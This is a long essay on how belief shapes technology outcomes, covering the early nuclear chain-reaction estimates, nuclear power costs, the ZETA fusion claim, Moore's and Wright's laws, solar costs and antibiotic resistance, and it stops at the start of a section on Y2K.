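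It was still unclear whether fission released neutrons. Szilard thought it probably did and wanted physicists to keep the matter secret from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, answered "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard tells this story in *The Intellectual Migration*. He borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an afternoon.

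People who warn about AI like this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's reply. But that reply came more than five years later, after the discovery of fission. Szilard's colleagues had good reason to doubt him in 1934, because he had no material that could make his idea work. In 1939 he had uranium, and an estimate of 10 percent was no reason to ignore him.

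### How a chain reaction grows

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes:

*k* = neutrons released per fission × fraction of them that cause another fission

The other neutrons escape from the uranium or enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting. In 1939 researchers in Paris estimated that each fission released 3.5 neutrons, and researchers in New York estimated 2. The correct figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction can sustain itself if at least 40 percent of the neutrons cause another fission. The table shows how sharply the outcome changes around that point.

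| Fraction of neutrons causing fission | *k* | Fissions in the 80th generation, per original fission |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.9 | 0.0002 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 44% | 1.1 | about 2,000 |
| 80% | 2 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A reactor runs at *k* = 1, while a bomb needs a *k* well above 1. If each fission causes two more (*k* = 2), ten doublings give about a thousand fissions, twenty about a million, and eighty about 10²⁴. That many uranium atoms weigh roughly half a kilogram, and splitting them releases as much energy as about 9,000 tons of TNT. Half the energy comes from the last generation, so the uranium must hold together until then.

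Natural uranium makes this difficult because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. In February 1939 Niels Bohr, a leading atomic theorist, suggested that slow neutrons were splitting uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent. The two kinds are chemically almost identical, so they are very hard to separate. In April Bohr concluded that a bomb was out of the question, because separating enough uranium-235 would take the entire efforts of a country.

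Another way to raise *k* was to mix natural uranium with a light material that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, so the mixture might sustain a reaction. This works for a reactor but not for a bomb, because each generation takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. Once the heat burst the casing, the uranium would expand in about that time and stop the reaction, and the explosion would be no bigger than that of ordinary explosives.

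### The estimate of 1940

In early 1940 Otto Frisch, by then in Birmingham, asked another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, what would happen in a lump of pure uranium-235. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they began with the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. This distance is 1/(*nσ*), where *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and *σ* is the cross section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron. Uranium metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre has an *n* of about 3.8 × 10²². They guessed that *σ* was 10⁻²³ square centimetres, which gives 2.6 centimetres.

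A larger sphere has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escape, and at a critical size *k* reaches 1. Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius at 0.8 times the distance a neutron travels, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere weighing about 600 grams. They estimated that each generation would take less than three billionths of a second, so eighty would take about a fifth of a millionth of a second. A large part of the energy would therefore be released before the uranium flew apart.

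Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, puts the correct critical mass of uranium-235 at about 46 kilograms and attributes Frisch and Peierls's error to their guess for the cross section *σ*. Their critical radius was only about four times too small, but mass depends on the cube of the radius, so they underestimated the mass by a factor of 77. Historians of physics still disagree about how excusable this was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) criticises them for ignoring neutron scattering and for inventing a cross section twenty times larger than the one known in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, considers their cross section not unreasonable at the time. As Frisch and Peierls acknowledged, nobody had yet bombarded separated uranium-235 with fast neutrons.

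The mistake may have helped the project. Frisch and Peierls thought that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of fairly pure uranium-235 a day. At that rate, producing a critical mass of 600 grams would take six days, and one of 46 kilograms would take fifteen months. A British official who read the larger figure in 1940, with a German invasion possible, might well have put the memorandum aside. Instead, according to Badash and colleagues, it revived British research that was in danger of ending and encouraged the faltering American project.

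Fermi meanwhile worked on a reactor made of natural uranium and graphite, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. His group built dozens of experimental piles, and on 2 December 1942, in Chicago, one of them sustained a chain reaction that Fermi could start, control and stop. Wattenberg (1993), in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, stresses that the experiment was quantitative and that Fermi decided on every cautious step. Larger reactors then turned uranium-238 into plutonium, a new element that also sustains a chain reaction. The first atomic bomb, tested at Trinity in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, used plutonium.

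### What belief could and could not change

Physicists' funding depended on how much others believed in their work. Szilard's first neutron experiment depended on a loan of $2,000. The American navy offered another laboratory $1,500 in 1939. By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, had cost about $2 billion.

Beliefs about the bomb also affected who knew what, and when. Szilard persuaded Fermi and several others to hold back their results, but in March 1939 Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which ended the attempt at secrecy. The group published a second paper on 22 April. Within about a week, German officials had met and decided to collect all the uranium in Germany, and the British government was asking about Belgium's supplies. Fear that Germany might build a bomb led Szilard to draft a letter for Albert Einstein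 to send to President Roosevelt. That fear helped lead to the American bomb, but it was largely mistaken, because Germany never came close to building one.

None of this could change *k*. Szilard believed for years that beryllium would produce a chain reaction, but it did not. In 1939 he and Fermi were inclined to think uranium in ordinary water would sustain one, until the physicist George Placzek pointed out that water absorbs too many neutrons. If uranium-235 had released one neutron per fission instead of about 2.5, *k* could never have exceeded 1, and the $2 billion spent on the Manhattan Project would not have produced a bomb.

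As with passenger aeroplanes, belief affected whether and when anyone built a uranium bomb, but not whether one was possible. The Germans worked with the same physics but did not build a bomb.

### Electricity too cheap to meter

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, told a meeting of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted the end of great famines and much longer lives. No commercial nuclear plant was running when he spoke. The first in America, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, sent power to the grid in December 1957, according to the Atlantic Council, a research institute.

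Defenders of nuclear power have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which joins light nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones. He supported a fusion programme that was still secret, so he could not have mentioned it publicly. In 1980 a trade group collected support for this reading from his son, former AEC staff and a biographer.

Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no support in Strauss's papers for the claim that he was referring to fusion. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Wellock reports that the staff's suggestions for the speech concerned reactors and other fission work. A few days later, reporters asked Strauss about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", and he said that the day might be close at hand and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion a very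 long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss probably meant fission but was speaking for himself. Strauss had told his audience that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions.

Electricity companies disliked the phrase because fuel was a small part of customers' bills, and the president of one company called the claim a myth. Suppose a household pays $100 a month for electricity, of which $20 is for fuel, $40 for the power station and $40 for the wires and the company's other costs. Free fuel lowers the bill to $80, but if the nuclear station costs twice as much to build as the old one, the bill rises to $120.

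The power stations turned out to be the expensive part. In 1986 the US Energy Information Administration found that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their original estimates. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the expected $14 billion. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper as factories made more of them.

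Delay makes a reactor more expensive even when the amount of work stays the same. A company that borrows $1 billion at the end of each year for five years, at 8 percent interest, owes $5.9 billion when the reactor is finished. If the same $5 billion of work is spread evenly over ten years, the company owes $7.2 billion and starts selling electricity five years later.

People disagree about what caused the overruns. Critics of regulation blame safety rules that changed during construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, and forced builders to redo finished work. But costs were already rising quickly before the accident. Others blame American utilities for ordering many different designs, so that builders learned little from one plant to the next. France built series of nearly identical reactors, and its costs still rose, though by less. South Korea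 also repeated its designs and reported falling costs, but its wages, regulator and state-controlled industry differ so much from America's that no single cause stands out. High interest rates and the loss of builders' skills after orders dried up also raised costs in America. All of these probably contributed, and none of them comes from the laws of physics.

Some of the costs of nuclear power depend on belief. Public fear of accidents led to stricter rules and lawsuits, which lengthened construction and raised costs. High costs then discouraged orders that might have kept experienced builders at work. Strauss's prediction of cheap electricity therefore failed in a situation where beliefs affected the outcome, although no market price was involved.

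### The ZETA announcement

Fusion is harder to start than fission because nuclei repel each other. A gas of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, must reach millions of degrees before its nuclei regularly collide hard enough to fuse. In ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that started up in 1957 at the Harwell laboratory in England, a powerful electric current heated and squeezed the gas. ZETA soon produced bursts of about a million neutrons, as fusing deuterium would.

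In late January 1958 John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, who had split lithium in 1932, announced the result to 400 reporters. ITER, the organisation building an international fusion machine in France, reports in *Back to the future* that he claimed temperatures of five million degrees and compared the discovery favourably with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched a few months earlier. When reporters pressed him, he said he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from fusion. The next day a Daily Mail headline promised "unlimited fuel for millions of years", according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*.

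The neutrons could also have come from an unstable current in ZETA, which could create strong electric fields that drove a few nuclei to high speed. These could fuse with slow nuclei even in a gas much too cool for ordinary fusion. In a gas hot enough for ordinary fusion, nuclei move in all directions, so the neutrons should have the same average energy on every side. If a few fast nuclei all move the same way, neutrons thrown forward should carry more energy than those thrown backward. Basil Rose, a physicist at Harwell, measured the energies and found such a difference.

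In May the British atomic authority said that at least 95 percent of ZETA's neutrons had not come from a hot gas. A fast nucleus usually loses its energy in the cool gas before it can fuse, so the machine uses far more energy accelerating nuclei than it gets back. Rutherford had pointed out this problem with Cockcroft's protons in 1933. The Science Museum Group calls ZETA a "false hope".

Excitement overrode judgement at Harwell, according to the foreword to Hendry and Lawson's history, *Fusion research in the UK 1945-1960*. Cockcroft's 90 percent confidence was too high, but he allowed for being wrong, and most headlines left that out. The excitement had no effect on the neutrons' energy. Because Harwell had better instruments than its critics and was willing to use them, its own staff refuted the claim within four months.

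Fusion power, the larger hope, may still succeed, but as of late 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers that delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. That was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than it put into the fuel, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Under its 2024 schedule, ITER will not start using its full-power fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, until 2039. Private companies promise earlier dates.

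### Failure without traders

The nuclear claims failed for reasons unrelated to arbitrage. Cockcroft misread a measurement, and Strauss overlooked the cost of buildings. New-era claims can therefore fail outside the stock market too. These three cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often such claims fail outside finance. Estimating that would take surveys of technology forecasts.

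The bomb shows how a poor forecasting record can mislead. A sceptic who dismissed atomic energy because people had predicted it wrongly for thirty years would have been right every year until 1938, then badly wrong within a few months. Counting failed predictions about radium could not reveal that uranium splits. But unlike the earlier forecasters, Szilard could say exactly what was missing: an element that gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. Once Hahn and Strassmann had found fission, an afternoon's experiment could test the main remaining doubt, whether uranium was such an element.

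There was no such experiment for Strauss's claim. Cheap electricity depended on builders, regulators, lenders and the price of coal over several decades, and any of them could prevent it. The bomb also had to meet an easier standard. It had to work a few times, for a government at war that would pay almost anything, while a reactor has to sell electricity for less than its competitors year after year.

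## Computer chips and solar panels

Strauss predicted cheap nuclear electricity, but public fear helped to make it expensive. Belief can also help a forecast come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted how fast computer chips would improve, and the industry later adopted his forecast as its timetable. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments and manufacturers bet that they would, while official forecasters expected much less progress.

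### Moore's forecast and its revision

A chip is a piece of silicon with many electronic components, mostly transistors, which are tiny switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to make the cost per component as low as possible. The package around a chip then cost far more than the silicon inside it, so manufacturers saved money by putting more components in each package. A $1 package adds 10 cents to the cost of each component if it holds 10, and 2 cents if it holds 50. But a bigger circuit is more likely to contain a defect, and throwing away half the chips doubles the cost of the rest. Moore estimated that the cheapest number in 1965 was about 50 components. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

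Moore had only a few years of data, but he also had an engineering argument. At the spacing manufacturers had already achieved, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, so the forecast did not depend on a new discovery. He was nearly right. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in those ten years, one fewer than he forecast.

In a 1975 speech, *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then a co-founder of Intel, broke the growth down into its causes. He calculated that since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20 times in area and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely, which together explain a 640-fold increase. The number of components had grown about 65,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 100 had to come from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Moore thought designers had almost no waste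 left to eliminate and could gain at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the number of components every 1.7 years. He predicted a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

People often quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. That rate fits later memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years, but Moore said in the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore* that he never said 18 months.

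Belief probably had little effect in the first ten years. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) recalls that executives from Texas Instruments and other companies were already making forecasts in 1964, so people in the industry could see a trend without his help.

### How the forecast became a plan

By 1996 Moore was calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He said everyone in the industry knew that a company would fall behind if it did not stay close to the curve. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes both Moore and the computer scientist Carver Mead, who had calculated how far transistors could shrink. Mead said that Moore's law was about human belief and that Moore had given people "permission to believe that it would keep going".

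*Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) explains why companies stuck to the schedule even though it may not have been the most profitable one for the industry. Suppose a chipmaker can bring out its next generation of chips in three years, or in two years for an extra $300 million. If its rivals take two years and it takes three, it loses $500 million of sales. If its rivals take three years, arriving early earns it only $200 million. It therefore matches whatever schedule it expects its rivals to follow. Either schedule can last, and a forecast that everyone believes determines which one they follow. Depositors in a bank run also act on what they expect others to do, but among chipmakers the shared expectation leads to faster progress.

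Suppliers need such an expectation even more than chipmakers do. A chip factory uses chemicals and equipment from many companies, including lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. A new lithography machine is useless until the chemicals that work with it are ready. If all the suppliers expect chipmakers to want a new generation in 1998, each can start work years earlier without waiting for the others. Chipmakers can then buy everything they need in 1998, which makes everyone more confident about the next date.

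In the 1990s the American industry turned this expectation into a written plan. Fear of Japanese competition had led the government to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe a 1992 workshop, chaired by Moore, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government listed what the industry would need for each generation of chips until 2007. They also set cost targets, such as allotting 35 percent of the cost of processing silicon to lithography. Many organisations then used the roadmap to decide what to invest in.

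For the next roadmap, in 1994, the organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold until 2010, with chips quadrupling in complexity every three years. Many experts doubted this, but the organisers kept the assumption, partly because the experts could not agree on how much progress would slow.

It is hard to say how much the roadmaps sped up chip development. Chipmakers brought out one generation a year earlier than the 1994 roadmap had planned, and the 1997 edition scheduled the next one earlier too. The 1999 edition planned a return to a slower pace, but the following generation again took only two years. Chipmakers kept moving faster than planned, so they were not simply following the roadmaps, and Flamm points out that Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also pressing them. He thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordination from the effect of the announcement, which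 gave suppliers reason to expect a faster pace.

Competing chipmakers could use Moore's forecast without cooperating. Moore told Scientific American that his curve was the best thing he ever did for Japanese chipmakers, because it showed them where the industry was going. Mollick (2006) argues that foreign competition led the industry to treat the law as a fact. Programmers also wrote for the faster chips they expected, and their programs gave customers a reason to buy those chips. Schaller cites a Microsoft count in which its Basic software grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later.

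### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The loop worked because smaller transistors really were better. In his 1965 article Moore had already noted that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in detail, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses as it switches is proportional to

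capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance is the amount of charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount, and frequency is how often the transistor switches. The table shows what happens when engineers make every dimension 30 percent smaller and run the transistor about 40 percent faster.

| | Old transistor | Smaller, with 30 percent lower voltage | Smaller, with the same voltage |
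|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Area | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Until the mid-2000s, engineers could lower the voltage with each generation, which gave them twice as many transistors, each running faster, without making the chip hotter. A transistor switches on when its voltage passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold doesn't switch off completely, and the leakage grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt by which the threshold is lowered. Once leakage used up a large share of a chip's power, engineers had to keep the voltage at around one volt. If they had continued to raise the frequency, each generation would then have doubled the heat per square millimetre.

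Intel expected the design of its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 gigahertz, or 10 billion cycles a second. It never sold one faster than 3.8 gigahertz, and in 2004 it cancelled the successor. Intel's belief in rising speeds and its heavy investment in them did not change how much current leaked from the transistors. Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that programmers can divide up.

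### Rising costs, and the state of Moore's law in 2026

Schaller quotes Robert Noyce, another founder of Intel, who wrote in 1977 that economics would probably limit miniaturisation before physics did. For a long time, economics favoured miniaturisation. Flamm estimates that in the 1980s and 1990s the cost of processing a given area of good silicon stayed roughly constant. Every three years, lines became 30 percent finer, which halved the area of a component and therefore its cost, a fall of 21 percent a year. Better designs increased the annual fall to about 30 percent.

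The cost of a given area of silicon has since risen because factories have become more expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, put the cost of one recent factory at about $20 billion. Suppose a $10 billion factory processes 5 million wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, before its equipment is out of date. The factory must then recover $2,000 per wafer. If the next factory costs $20 billion and processes as many wafers, it must recover $4,000 per wafer, and engineers have to fit twice as many transistors on each one to keep the factory's cost per transistor the same. Around 2001, about two dozen companies made chips of the most advanced generation, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in large numbers.

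Research has become more expensive as well. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measured the number of researchers as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Over about four decades, the research effort needed for each doubling therefore doubled roughly every ten years. Moore's forecast kept coming true because companies that believed in it kept spending more to meet it.

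In 2026, Moore's law still holds for the number of transistors in the largest processors, but not for transistor density or cost. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell, released in 2024, has 208 billion, which is 26 doublings in 53 years. But Blackwell consists of two pieces of silicon side by side, each close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print. Transistors are shrinking much more slowly than they used to. TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025, about three years after the previous generation, and says that a typical chip has about 15 percent more transistors in the same area. On the old schedule, the number would have at least doubled. Clock speeds have risen only modestly since 2004, and the cost of a transistor no longer halves with each generation.

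People who predicted the end of Moore's law were wrong for decades. Schaller quotes two historians who wrote in 1982 that nobody expected it to hold for much longer. Moore himself accepted that it had to end. *No Exponential is Forever*, on the engineering history site ETHW, reproduces a speech in which he said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever.

### Wright's law and solar forecasts

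Moore's law ties progress to the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, tied it to production instead. He proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is Wright's law, and it can be written as

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

where *r* is the fall per doubling. If *r* is 20 percent, a product that starts at $100 costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten. Ten doublings mean about 1,000 times as much total output, so a new product can go through them quickly, while a factory that has already made a billion units must make another billion for the next one.

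The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production since the 1970s. Official forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. The IEA says it publishes scenarios based on governments' existing and announced policies, not forecasts. This explains part of the gap, since governments later did more than they had promised. But many of its reports in the 2010s showed yearly installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising.

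Cost projections were also too pessimistic. Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020, from models that climate researchers use. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year, and no projection exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. At the average projected rate, a panel that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020, rather than about $20.

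The gloomy official projections were not self-fulfilling, because enough people acted on a different belief. A German law of 2000 guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for twenty years, and manufacturers, many of them Chinese, built factories to supply the panels. Supporters of such subsidies argue that they increase production, which lowers costs until the product can compete without help. The projections may have discouraged other governments and investors, but nobody can observe how much solar power the world would have built without them.

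### Does output cut costs, or the other way round?

The case for subsidies depends on output causing the fall in cost. What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, gives an example in which it doesn't. Suppose the cost of a panel falls by 20 percent every two years because of discoveries made elsewhere, and each fall leads people to double their total purchases. Cost would then fall by 20 percent with each doubling of total output, as Wright's law predicts. But a government that paid for extra panels would not make them cheaper.

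*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions another possibility. Companies may see from high output that a product can make money, and so put more effort into improving it. Costs then fall because companies expect profits rather than because workers have had more practice.

Data from most industries can't show whether costs fall with total output or with time, because total output usually grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every two years, a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling is also a fall of about 11 percent a year, and no statistical method can separate the two explanations.

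Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, got around this by studying American production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed and cared much less about price, so falling costs were not the main reason for rising orders. Production also rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily. Ford, for example, began making an armoured car in May 1943 and was producing 400 a month by September. Output had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling, roughly in line with the growing total that Ford had built.

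Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, and data on the overall fall in cost of more than 500 military products. They attribute about half of the fall in cost to experience in making the product and about half to a general trend over time unrelated to that experience. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

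If the same split held for solar panels, a government that caused ten extra doublings would cut the cost to about a third, not to 11 percent. But aeroplanes and lorries may be a poor guide to solar panels, and the effect varied widely between wartime products. Lafond and colleagues also could not separate practice from research or anything else that grows with production. Even so, a large part of the cost decline seems to come from output, so people who expect a product to become cheap can help make it cheap by buying or building it early.

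### The opposite of pricing in

Chips and solar panels show that, in engineering, believing a forecast can help it come true. Engineers who believe that chips will improve on schedule do the work that improves them. In financial markets, traders who expect a profit change the price by acting on that belief, which uses up the profit.

A technology can develop as forecast while its investors lose money. In 2008 the German company Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells, and its investors were right that solar power would grow enormously. Q-Cells filed for insolvency in 2012, partly because competitors who shared that optimism had built so many factories that prices collapsed. The same competition made solar power cheap, as forecasters had predicted.

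Belief in a forecast helps it come true only if the technology improves with effort. Builders of American nuclear reactors also expected to get better with practice, but their costs rose, and a country that builds a hundred reactors doubles its total fewer than seven times. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compare AI forecasts to Moore's law in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), because optimistic forecasts attract money and talent.

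## Antibiotics and the year 2000 computer fault

Chips and solar panels improved as people made more of them, but antibiotics become less effective as people use them, because the bacteria that survive a drug multiply. In the late 1990s, warnings that computers would fail in the year 2000 led organisations to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and people still argue about whether those repairs prevented a disaster. In both cases people's actions may have changed the outcome.

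### The hope that infectious disease was nearly beaten

In the decades after the Second World War, doctors had good reason to be optimistic about infections. Chemists had developed twelve classes of antibiotics, vaccines had almost ended polio in rich countries, and smallpox was disappearing. In the 1950s a writer for Time noted that the virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet had completely rewritten his book on infectious disease, because doctors now had cures for illnesses they could once only describe.

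The best-known expression of this optimism is probably a fabrication. Writers often say that William Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, declared it time to "close the book on infectious diseases". Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no evidence that he said it. A popular book gave a 1967 speech as the source, but in that speech he said "warning flags are still flying". In 1968 he told an audience at Johns Hopkins University that public health should turn towards chronic illness, but that infections would always require vigilance.

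Spellberg and Taylor-Blake trace the legend to a 1989 conference on new viruses, which Stewart did not attend. One organiser had heard about the Johns Hopkins speech from someone who had not been there either. A newspaper then put the words in quotation marks, and other writers copied them. The historian Snowden (2008) still repeated the story nearly twenty years later in *Emerging and reemerging diseases*.

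Burnet, a Nobel laureate, did write something similar. In the 1972 edition of his book, he and David White said the most likely forecast for infectious disease was that it would be "very dull". Scientific American's *In the Fight against Infectious Disease, Social Changes Are the New Medicine* also quotes his qualification that the pattern of disease had changed "temporarily at least". He and White allowed that a dangerous new disease might appear, but noted that none had for fifty years. Spellberg and Taylor-Blake found similar beliefs were common among medical leaders from 1948 until the mid-1980s.

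Burnet based his forecast on fifty quiet years, much as lenders before 2007 relied on the calm of the Great Moderation. Doctors recognised the first case of Ebola four years after the forecast and the first cases of AIDS nine years after it. By 2023 about 86 million people had caught HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Antibiotics did not cause either disease, and they don't work against viruses. The hope that infections were nearly beaten therefore failed only partly because of feedback from people's actions, which made bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

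### Fleming's warning

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, after a mould contaminated one of his culture plates and killed the bacteria around it. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) warned that patients might take too little of the drug. He said researchers could easily make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too weak to kill them, and the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too small a dose. The surviving bacteria become resistant, Mr X infects his wife, and she dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works.

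Bacteria don't have to learn anything for an infection to become resistant, though Fleming spoke of "educating" the microbes. Suppose an infection consists of ten billion cells, and chance errors in copying DNA have made 100 of them resistant to a drug. The drug kills all the others. The 100 survivors multiply to about 100,000 cells after 10 doublings, 100 million after 20 and 13 billion after 27. If the cells double every hour, the infection returns to its original size in little more than a day, and every cell is now resistant, compared with one in 100 million before treatment.

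Patients often recover anyway because their immune systems kill the survivors. Fleming had tested this defence in samples of human blood, where only about 5 percent of the staphylococci he added grew into colonies. When he added phenol, an older antiseptic, at a strength that destroyed the white blood cells but not the bacteria, all the staphylococci grew. Penicillin impressed him because it killed bacteria without harming white blood cells.

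A weak dose leaves many more bacteria for the immune system to clear. Suppose a million of the ten billion cells can survive a weak dose but not a full one. After a weak dose, about a million cells remain instead of 100, and they need only 14 doublings to restore the infection. Their descendants may acquire further changes that also protect them against a full dose. Fleming therefore advised people who used penicillin to "use enough".

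Even a correct, full dose favours resistance to some extent, because it also kills harmless bacteria throughout the body, which leaves more room for resistant ones. Unnecessary treatment does the same without helping the patient. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, blame continued overuse in medicine and farming for resistance.

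### How many people die from resistance

Naghavi and colleagues estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and that 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection that contributed to their deaths. Suppose 100 people die of a resistant infection, and 75 of them would have died even if the drugs had worked, perhaps because they were already very ill or reached hospital too late. Resistance caused the other 25 deaths, which the researchers call attributable and count in the first figure. The second figure includes all 100, which they call associated with resistance.

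Both figures come from statistical models, which also estimate values for countries without data. The researchers put the plausible range for attributable deaths at 1.00 to 1.28 million. An earlier study estimated 1.27 million for 2019. The lower figure for 2021 may not mean that resistance is declining, because infections other than COVID-19 fell during the pandemic.

Since 1990, deaths from antibiotic resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five, whom vaccines and cleaner water increasingly protect from infection. Among people aged 70 and over, they have risen by more than 80 percent. Naghavi and colleagues expect attributable deaths to reach 1.91 million a year by 2050 as the world's population ages.

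They also estimate that better care for severe infections, including better access to antibiotics, could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. New drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a large group, would prevent about 11 million. Many people still die because they can't get an antibiotic that would work, so reducing use everywhere would be the wrong response to resistance.

### Bacteria respond to use

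The reply about finance is right to assume that bacteria don't react to forecasts, but they do react to drugs. If two hospitals give the same doses to similar patients, resistant bacteria will spread equally fast in both, even if the doctors in one worry about resistance every day and the doctors in the other have never heard of it. Farmers who give antibiotics to healthy animals also contribute to resistance, whether or not they have an opinion about the future of infectious disease.

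Traders stop acting on a claim about profit when the profit has gone, but patients take antibiotics because they are ill. The harm from resistance also falls largely on other people, as it did on Mr X's wife, so patients have little reason to stop when the drug begins to lose its effect.

Belief still matters indirectly, because it influences how people use the drugs and whether anyone develops new ones. Doctors who think infections are no longer dangerous may prescribe carelessly, while those who take Fleming's warning seriously may prescribe less, which makes the warning slightly less likely to come true. But caution may also delay replacement drugs. Scientific American reports that most of the large companies that made antibiotics in the 1970s have stopped because they could not earn enough, and that at least six small companies with new antibiotics have recently gone bankrupt. One likely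 reason is that doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve, so few are sold.

Feedback therefore also occurs outside finance. A drug can lose its power because it succeeded and people used it widely. Beliefs about a drug, however, don't change its effect unless they change how people use it. Forecasters who promised a permanent victory over bacteria have little excuse for overlooking this feedback, since Fleming had described it before most patients had ever taken penicillin.

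### Two digits for the year

The year 2000 computer fault, often called Y2K, arose because programmers stored the year as two digits. They did this because memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, as the US Senate's special committee on the problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. They expected the programs to be replaced long before the century ended.

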